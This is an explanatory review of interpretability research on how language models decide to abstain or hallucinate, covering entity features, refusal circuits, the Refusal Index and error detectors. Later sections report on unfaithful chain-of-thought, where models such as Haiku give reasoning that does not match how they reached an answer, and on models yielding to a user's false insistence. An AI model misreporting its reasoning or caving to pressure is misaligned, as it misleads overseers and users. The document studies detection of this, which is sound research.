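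After training on unassociated hallucinations, the model declined to answer 82% of new prompts that had led to such hallucinations, but only 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly. So when the model had knowledge of the subject to draw on, it declined about equally often whether its original answer was right or wrong. After training on associated hallucinations, it declined only 33% even of new prompts that had led to the same kind of hallucination.

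These results support the explanation of the Karpathy example. If abstention depends on a signal that the model knows nothing about the subject, it will not prevent errors in which the model misuses what it does know. But the study did not examine known-entity or can't-answer features, so it doesn't show that the same circuit is responsible.

### A feature that predicts errors

Ferrando and colleagues found more encouraging evidence that a model's internal states reflect whether its answer will be right. They studied the chat version of the original 2-billion-parameter Gemma and considered only questions it had answered. They looked at the model's state at a formatting token just before the reply, where information about the whole question may collect.

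For each sparse autoencoder feature in layer 13 of 18, they compared its average value before correct and wrong answers:

$$t = \frac{\mu_{\text{correct}} - \mu_{\text{error}}}{\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{correct}}^2/n_{\text{correct}} + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2/n_{\text{error}}}}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average value of the feature, $\sigma$ its standard deviation and $n$ the number of answers. A large difference counts for less if the feature's values vary widely or there are few answers. As with the entity features, the researchers compared each feature's weakest result across the entity types and chose the feature for which that result was strongest. They left out basketball players because the model declined nearly all questions about them.

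The chosen feature had an AUROC of 73.2 out of 100. In ordinary web text, it is active on passages about missing information, such as the cause of a fire still under investigation or a patient's condition that the police have not disclosed. Ferrando and colleagues call it an "unknown" feature and suggest that it represents uncertainty.

This feature is more likely than the entity features to carry information about the answer itself, because the researchers selected it by whether answers were right. But the questions covered both familiar and unfamiliar names, and the model presumably made more errors about the unfamiliar ones. A feature that responded only to unfamiliar names would therefore also predict errors. The score of 73.2 doesn't show that the feature can distinguish right from wrong answers about equally familiar names, a task on which the detectors tested on Llama 3 did badly.

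Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (*No Answer Needed*, 2025) provide broader evidence from models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal state after it had read a question but before it began to answer, and trained a linear classifier on that state to predict whether the answer would be right. A classifier trained on trivia questions also worked on other sets of factual questions, so it had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. Its score also correlated strongly with whether models replied "I don't know". The direction that the classifier found in the model's internal state therefore seems to be related to both accuracy and abstention, although a correlation doesn't show that the direction affects whether the model answers.

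Similar signals exist outside factual questions. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports a classifier that used a model's internal state to predict whether its code would pass its tests, with a score of 0.881 for the predictions. Predictions from prompt length alone scored 0.657, so the researchers also tested the classifier after removing the part of the internal state that prompt length could explain. The equivalent test for factual questions would remove the effect of the name's familiarity.

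The signal may also be harder to read when a model reasons before it answers. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports that when OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B reasoned at length, a linear classifier predicted its success with a score of only 0.64. A small neural network scored 0.76 on the same task, which suggests that the model still encoded some of the information in a more complicated form.

### Asking the model whether it knows

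Asking the model is simpler, but when Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 "Are you sure you know…?", it leaned towards "yes" even for names it had no facts about.

If asked whether it knows who Andrej Karpathy is, Haiku could correctly say yes and still be unable to name one of his papers, because the question is about his name and doesn't mention any particular fact.

Asking how confident the model is in a specific answer comes closer to what a user wants to know. But Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that their classifier predicted errors better than the models' stated confidence did. The models' internal states therefore contained information about their accuracy that their stated confidence did not fully reflect.

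### Stored facts that a model can't always recall

A model can recall a fact in response to one question and fail to recall it in response to another, which makes it harder to judge whether the model should have answered.

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* gives separate definitions of storing and knowing a fact. For each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, the researchers asked 13 models several questions, eight times each. Let $g(q)$ be the share of correct responses to question $q$. Then

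$$\text{stored: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for some } q \in \mathcal{E}_f, \qquad \text{known: } g(q) > 0.5 \text{ for every } q \in Q_f.$$

The set $\mathcal{E}_f$ contains two easy tasks, in which the model sees the passage leading up to the fact and has to supply the fact. The set $Q_f$ contains four questions without that passage. Two ask for the fact in the order the article gives it, and two ask for it in reverse. For instance, a model may be able to say where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

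By these definitions, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed fifth. Without time to reason, it recalled 84.6% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63.3% of those from the unpopular ones. A model that abstained on every unfamiliar name would therefore withhold many facts it has stored.

GPT-5 also recalled fewer stored facts when the question reversed the order in the article (74%) than when it followed that order (82.9%). With multiple-choice options, reverse questions were no harder than forward ones for any of the 13 models, which suggests that the models had stored the connection but could not always produce the answer. When the reasoning models reasoned before answering, they recalled 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had failed to recall directly.

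Rewording the questions had no significant effect in 104 statistical tests. However, these tests compared overall scores, so they could miss cases where rewording made some facts easier to recall and others harder. Shi and colleagues found individual answers that switched when they changed the wording or context of a question.

Earlier turns in a conversation can affect a model's answer much more than rewording the question does. *Knowledge After Collapse* (Dutta, Patil and Bajaj, 2026) began with questions that a model answered correctly when they were worded in two different ways. A simulated user insisted on a particular false answer until the model accepted it. The researchers then changed the record of the conversation and repeated the question, telling the model to answer from its own knowledge and ignore earlier claims.

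Llama 3.2 3B answered 16 of 46 such cases correctly when given the full conversation, and 42 when the conversation was replaced with the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The subject and the weights were the same in both conditions, so neither an unfamiliar name nor a missing fact can explain the difference. The effect was not statistically reliable in the Qwen and DeepSeek models tested, so it may be a weakness of particular models.

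### The first token of a missing answer

A small hint may be enough to get a model to produce a fact it has stored but fails to recall. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model continue. They tested 16 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families on questions with answers at least two tokens long. Depending on the model, the hint corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors.

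The hint also narrows the possible answers, so someone who doesn't know where the 1900 Olympics took place might guess "Paris" from the letter P. Sok and colleagues therefore checked whether the models could reach the same answers without the hint. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote out its reasoning in 16 separate attempts, at least one attempt was correct for 77% of the errors that the hint had corrected, compared with 59% of all errors. The hint therefore seems to work mainly on facts that the model can sometimes recall without it.

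In another test, they gave the model the first token of either the correct answer or a wrong answer of the same type, such as "London" instead of "Paris". The model had assigned the two tokens about equal probability, and the correct one was not among its top candidates. Four models continued the correct token more confidently than the wrong one in 60% to 67% of cases. This is clearly better than chance, so the models had some information about the right answer even when they would not have produced it.

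But that information was seldom enough to correct an error. Llama 3.1 8B usually continued its own wrong start to an answer more confidently than the correct start, so searching through possible first letters helped little. *Inside-Out* (2025) describes an extreme case, in which a model ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate but failed to produce it in 1,000 attempts. A model can therefore store a fact and still be unable to detect that its answer is wrong.

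### Measuring whether models decline the right questions

Counting how often a model abstains doesn't show whether it abstains on the right questions. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose a measure called the *Refusal Index*. It is the rank correlation between a model's probability of declining a question, $r_i$, and its probability of getting the question wrong if it has to answer, $w_i$:

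$$\text{Refusal Index} = \text{corr}\big(\text{rank}(r_i),\, \text{rank}(w_i)\big).$$

A score of 1 means the model is always more likely to decline questions it is more likely to get wrong, and a score of 0 means its refusals are unrelated to its errors.

The researchers can't observe these probabilities directly, so they estimate the index from two runs. In the first, the model may decline. In the second, it has to answer the questions it declined. Suppose, for example, that a model declines 40 questions out of 100 and gets 15 of the other 60 wrong. When it has to answer the 40 it declined, it gets 30 wrong. Pan and colleagues assume that each refusal and each error occurs when a hidden, normally distributed score passes a threshold. They find the correlation $\rho$ between the two scores that best fits the counts, here about 0.70, and convert it to a rank correlation:

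$$\frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2} \approx 0.69.$$

Pan and colleagues tested 16 models from 2024 and 2025. Telling a model to be more cautious made it decline more often but hardly changed its index, which measures how well it chooses which questions to decline. Accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index between models. The company that made the model predicted the index better. Claude models scored highest, while the Gemini and GPT-4.1 models scored lower than their accuracy would predict. This suggests that abstention depends on how developers train a model as well as on how many facts it has stored.

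The index also depended on the surrounding text. For five open models, it averaged 0.48 on ordinary questions based on Wikipedia. It fell to 0.24 when the prompt contained conflicting information and to 0.32 when it included a text without the answer.

### Which question each method answers

These methods can seem to disagree about whether a model "knows" something because they measure different things.

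| Method | What it mainly measures | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Known- and unknown-entity features | Whether the name is familiar | Whether the model has the fact requested |
| "Are you sure you know…?" | Whether the model reports the name as familiar | Whether the report is reliable, and which facts it covers |
| Blocking attention to the name | Whether the answer depends on the name | Whether the answer is right |
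| Completing the original passage | Whether the model has stored the fact | Whether it can recall the fact without the passage |
| Supplying the first token | Whether the model can complete the answer | How much the hint gives away |
| Uncertainty feature and classifiers | Whether the answer is likely to be right | Whether they work when names are equally familiar |
| Refusal Index | Whether abstention follows errors | What the model bases its abstention on |

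The difference between recognising a name and knowing the answer matters even for a model that seems to abstain perfectly. Suppose Llama 3 declined exactly the 7,381 prompts that led to unassociated hallucinations. Because it would have answered all of them wrongly, its Refusal Index on the two-run test would be 1, the highest possible. But 1,406 of its remaining 4,912 answers (29%) would still be false, and most of these errors would be about fairly well-known subjects.

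## Whether the findings hold for other prompts, models and tasks

The evidence for a default refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from questions about four people: Michael Batkin, Michael Jordan, Josh Batson and Andrej Karpathy. That is too few to show how often the model abstains because of this default. Lindsey and colleagues report no survey of abstention comparable to their survey of harmful requests, in which they traced 200 prompts and found several dozen features that consistently influenced the refusal.

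### What a selected case can support

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from their graphs on about a quarter of prompts, and their published cases come from that quarter. They call these cases "existence proofs" and acknowledge that the sample is biased by what their tools can detect.

An existence proof shows that a particular model used a particular mechanism on a particular prompt. If Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in getting from Dallas to Austin even once, then it's false that language models only ever look up whole answers. But one case doesn't show how common the mechanism is.

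Suppose researchers traced 100 questions about obscure people, got readable graphs for 25, and found the can't-answer features active in all 25. The circuit might operate on all 100 questions or only on those 25. The researchers couldn't treat the 25 as a random sample, because the method tends to fail on certain kinds of computation. For example, a mechanism that worked mainly through attention would rarely appear in a readable graph, however common it was.

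Lindsey and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied how Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In about half of the poems, features for a possible rhyming word were active before the model began the second line. They can't tell whether the model plans ahead only some of the time or whether the transcoder lacks features for the planned words in the other poems.

To guard against flattering results, the researchers labelled and grouped the features before running the interventions, and tried to choose their cases before testing them. They also published the failed intervention on the Jordan question. How the cases were selected is therefore a bigger problem for claims about how common these mechanisms are than for claims that they exist.

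### An addition feature outside arithmetic

The lookup feature for 6 and 9 in the circuit for 36+59 provides the best evidence that a mechanism extends beyond the prompt where researchers found it. Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for other places where the feature was active.

One example was a table of astronomical observations. Earlier observations had lasted 38 or 39 minutes and a new one began at minute 6, so the model had to predict that it would end at minute 45. Another example was a table of business costs that rose by about $9,000 a month, where the next figure after $26,880 was $35,820.

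The feature was also active in academic citations, including one to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so the year of a volume is

$$1959 + 36 = 1995.$$

In the attribution graph for the citation, five features that are also active in plain sums combine with features for journals founded around 1960 and for journals founded in years ending in 0. The citation contains no plus sign and doesn't mention 1959, so the model seems to recall roughly when the journal began and compute the year from that.

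Suppressing the lookup feature had a weak direct effect on the output, but its effect through the features for the sum was strong enough to change the prediction. Swapping it for the 9-and-9 feature turned 1995 into 1998. Together, these results are good evidence that the model uses the same component for citations as for sums.

It's less clear how widely the model reuses the feature. Lindsey and colleagues looked at texts on which the feature was already active, so their results don't show how often the model uses it when a text requires addition. They also don't know how the model detects that a citation requires addition.

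Comparing graphs can understate how much two prompts have in common. A transcoder may split one mechanism among several features, so that two prompts share the mechanism but not the features. Pruning can hide shared features too. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese and identified 27 features that seemed independent of language. Of these, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 remained in all three pruned graphs.

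### Entity features in three models

Ferrando and colleagues repeated their main experiments on the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. For each model, they selected new features and reran the tests on recent songs and on attention, again using ten random features for comparison.

| Test | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| New songs that activate the known-entity feature | 6% | 22% | 13.4% |
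| New songs that activate the unknown-entity feature | 53% | 55% | 76% |
| Random features that raised attention significantly less than the known-entity feature | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Random features that lowered attention significantly less than the unknown-entity feature | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

All three models have features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones, but the features' effects on behaviour are less consistent. Ferrando and colleagues report that steering and removing the features affected abstention similarly in the two larger models, but less than in the smallest one. In Llama, adding the unknown-entity feature increased abstention and removing its direction reduced it, but adding the known-entity feature did not make the model abstain less.

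This doesn't establish that the features matter less as models grow. Llama already declined most questions about unknown names without steering, so steering couldn't increase abstention much. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are also about the same size, yet the unknown-entity feature reliably lowered attention to names in Llama and hardly did in Gemma.

The choice of feature may explain that difference. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine of the ten random features did. The feature that best detects an unfamiliar name may therefore not be the one that most affects attention, so someone who tests only the best detector may wrongly conclude that a model lacks the mechanism.

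The Llama result, like the Gemma 2 2B result, casts doubt on whether familiarity switches off a default refusal in every model. But a single feature may capture too little of the familiarity signal, since refusals did disappear when Brzezinka shifted Gemma-4-12B's whole internal state towards familiarity.

### Moving Jordan's sport to Batkin

*entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a small replication in the base version of Gemma 2 2B, using transcoders instead of sparse autoencoders. After "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model assigns a probability of 12.1% to "golf" and 3.4% to "basketball".

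The experimenter found 4,697 features that were active when the prompt named Michael Jordan but not when it named Batkin, and activated them on the Batkin prompt. At their normal values, the features raised the probability of "basketball" to 8.7%. At twice those values, the probability rose to 12.5% and "basketball" became the top answer. At five times those values, it fell to 1.6% and the top answer was "course".

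The experiment may not support the post's conclusion that entity-recognition features are sufficient to make the model hallucinate, because the base model was already making up a sport for Batkin. The 4,697 features presumably also include some that link Jordan to basketball, so the experiment may have transferred a fact about Jordan without showing anything about how the model recognises names.

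Removing features gave weaker results. Switching off all 4,697 features on the Jordan prompt lowered the probability of "basketball" from 72.8% to 42.3%, but switching off the same number of random features had about the same effect. A smaller set of 106 features was active for Jordan, Barack Obama and Albert Einstein but for none of the unknown names. Switching these off caused a drop of 1.8%, compared with an average of 7% for 535 random features. The random set was five times as large, so the effect per feature was similar.

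The post suggests that the model spreads recognition over thousands of features. That could be true, but removing thousands of features at once damages the model so broadly that it could hide a smaller circuit. The experiment also can't test for a default refusal, because a base model doesn't have one.

The model completes an English sentence about the Eiffel Tower's location with "Paris" at 47.1% probability, but in Arabic its top answer is "Dubai", at 31.9%. Adding features from the Arabic prompt to a prompt about an invented tower raised the probability of "Dubai" from 2.8% to 7.5%. The same intervention can therefore transfer false associations as well as true ones, and the model may associate a name it knows in one language with wrong facts in another.

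### Automating the analysis of graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that someone with experience needs one to two hours to understand a graph when the method works. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would take 1,000 to 2,000 hours, not counting any interventions. Researchers will need to automate most of this work to find out how common a circuit is.

In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built a system that traces a circuit, groups its parts and describes each group in words. They tested it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with questions that name a city and ask for the capital of its state. The system traces individual MLP neurons, so its results don't depend on a transcoder.

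For a neuron with activity $m$, the system estimates how much each token of the prompt contributed to that activity and how much the neuron contributed to the score of each possible next token:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial\, \text{logit}_j}{\partial m},$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of token $i$. It then compares neurons in pairs. If $a$ is the similarity of their inputs and $b$ the similarity of their outputs, with negative values set to zero, the pair scores

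$$\frac{2ab}{a+b}.$$

Two neurons with an input similarity of 0.9 and an output similarity of 0.1 score 0.18, whereas the ordinary average would be 0.5. The system therefore tends to separate neurons that both respond to "Dallas" but promote different answers.

One language model describes each group, and another uses only the description to predict the group's inputs or outputs. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. The test covered eight groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". For inputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.77 on average and the human-written ones 0.78. For outputs, the automated descriptions scored 0.81 and the human-written ones 0.65.

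Arora and colleagues also ran their analyses on Qwen3 32B, which is about four times as large as the Llama model they studied, and applied the system to addition. The circuit that goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin has been found in Llama and, earlier, in Haiku and Gemma 2. This makes it one of the better-replicated circuits in the field and unlikely to be an artefact of cross-layer transcoders.

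But researchers already knew the answer to this task, and a person still had to choose the number of groups. The system also leaves out what determines where attention heads attend. A high score means that a description predicts the estimated influences well, but the description may still fail to predict what happens when someone changes the neurons.

*Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends attribution graphs to Gemma 3 4B, which takes images as well as text, but relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

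### From single cases to detectors

If errors produced the same pattern on many prompts, a program could detect them without anyone interpreting each graph. Two teams have built such detectors for errors in the reasoning that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct writes before it answers.

Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for mistakes in individual reasoning steps. They built a graph for each step with per-layer transcoders, then reduced each graph to numbers, such as how many features remained after pruning, which layers they were in and how densely they were connected. They trained a classifier to identify wrong steps from these numbers, without using the features' meanings.

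| Task | AUROC of the graph method | Best AUROC of another method | Correct steps flagged when it catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 0.76 | 0.59 | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 0.92 | 0.76 | 37% |
| School maths problems | 0.70 | 0.63 | 80% |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss. The list of numbers also includes the model's confidence in its output, but methods based on confidence alone did much worse.

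The detector is still not accurate enough to rely on. Only 0.2% of the steps in the logic task were wrong, so 10,000 steps would contain about 20 errors. To catch 19 of them, the detector would also flag about 7,900 correct steps.

Zhao and colleagues found that the traces of errors were "highly domain-specific", so a mistake in logic looks different from a mistake in arithmetic. A single internal signature for wrong answers therefore seems unlikely. They also corrected some faulty steps by changing individual features, which suggests that those features had contributed to the errors.

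Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, tried to detect when a model's written reasoning is unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, as when Haiku worked backwards from a hint. In each sentence of reasoning, they selected a few tokens that the model was uncertain about and that would most change what followed if replaced. They traced a small graph for these tokens and used a neural network to turn it into a vector. They then compared the resulting sequence of vectors with one based on the model's ordinary internal states for the same sentences, and treated a large mismatch as a sign of unfaithful reasoning.

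| Questions | Accuracy | F1 | Best accuracy of another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 69% | 61% | 58% |
| Common misconceptions | 78% | 72% | 68% |
| Algebra | 77% | 73% | 74% |
| Biology | 78% | 80% | 70% |

On logic questions, a language model that only read the reasoning had an F1 score of 59%, almost as high as the new detector's. The F1 score combines the share of unfaithful reasoning that a detector catches with the share of its warnings that are right.

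Shen and colleagues trained the detector on one kind of question and tested it on another. They then divided its F1 by the F1 of a detector trained on the second kind. The ratio was 0.91 from misconceptions to logic and 0.83 from biology to misconceptions. It was 1.04 from biology to logic, so the biology detector did slightly better on logic than the detector trained on logic, perhaps because the logic examples were a poor training set. Most ratios involving algebra were below 0.5. This is better evidence of generality than Zhao and colleagues found, but mathematics seems to need its own detector.

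A deeper problem with the labels is that people assigned them by looking for visible signs of unfaithful reasoning, such as steps that seem to justify an answer the model had already chosen. Haiku's explanation that it added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 has no such signs, because carrying the 1 is a valid method, but the model didn't use it. A detector trained on these labels may learn to recognise reasoning that people find suspicious and still miss explanations like this one.

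Computing requirements are another obstacle. Zhao and colleagues say their method takes too much computation for practical use, and it ran out of memory on two of the four datasets in Shen and colleagues' comparison. The newer detector roughly halved peak memory use by tracing fewer tokens.

### When the prompt contains the facts

In most research on recall, the model can get the requested fact only from its weights. Many applications instead put the facts in the prompt, often after searching a database, but models still give false answers.

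In *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) put 5,000 questions about films to the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. With each question they supplied up to 20 short statements, such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001". The statements always included the answer.

They measured two things while the model answered. The first was how far attention concentrated on the statements that link the question to the right answer. The second was how closely the model's internal states matched the supplied facts:

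$$\text{alignment} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \max_i \cos(h_t, g_i).$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the answer, $h_t$ is the model's state at token $t$ in a late layer, and $g_i$ is the model's own encoding of statement $i$.

When alignment was above the median and attention was spread widely, the model hallucinated on 5.0% of questions. When alignment was below the median, it hallucinated on 10.9% with concentrated attention and 22.2% with widely spread attention.

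Li and colleagues conclude that models hallucinate when attention concentrates on shortcuts and when the MLP layers revert to stored facts instead of using the supplied ones. Their results give little support to the claim about attention. Among poorly aligned answers, there were half as many hallucinations when attention was concentrated. This makes sense, because the "shortcut" in a simple question is the statement that contains the answer.

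The evidence on alignment is better, but alignment's correlation with correct answers was only 0.15, so alone it accounts for about 2% of the variation. Low alignment also doesn't show that the model used a stored fact instead, since the model could equally have guessed. Asking the same questions without the statements would show whether the wrong answers match what the model recalls. Li and colleagues report that the patterns extend to multi-step questions and to tables, where they can also help detect hallucinations.

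### Models that reason at length and search

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and its best-known circuits each explain the choice of a single token. Current frontier models often write long reasoning before they answer, and many can search the web.

Long reasoning makes attribution graphs harder to use. If a model has already written "Austin" in its reasoning, a graph of the final answer may show only that attention copied the word. The recall or guess that produced the word could lie hundreds of tokens earlier. Zhao and colleagues avoided reasoning models because searching and backtracking can obscure what happens in a single step.

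Reasoning could also make familiarity a less reliable guide to when a model should abstain. Reasoning helps models recall stored facts that they can't produce directly, but the familiarity signal appears as soon as the model reads a name, so it can't reflect what the model recalls later.

A model with a search tool might respond to an unknown-name signal by looking up Michael Batkin instead of apologising. The experiments on Haiku and Gemma 2 gave the models no search tool, so they can't show whether this happens. Once a model has search results, its task is closer to the film questions, but Llama 2 is too old to show how well current models use the facts they are given.

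Some research covers newer models. Vicentino looked for entity features in Qwen3.6-27B, a reasoning model. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro but measured only their answers. Neither study shows whether a frontier model has a default refusal like the one in Haiku.

Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that more advanced models will have more sophisticated ways of judging what they know. They also found that Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does, which makes it plausible that internal mechanisms change with capability. A more capable model might therefore still abstain when asked about Michael Batkin, but through a different mechanism.
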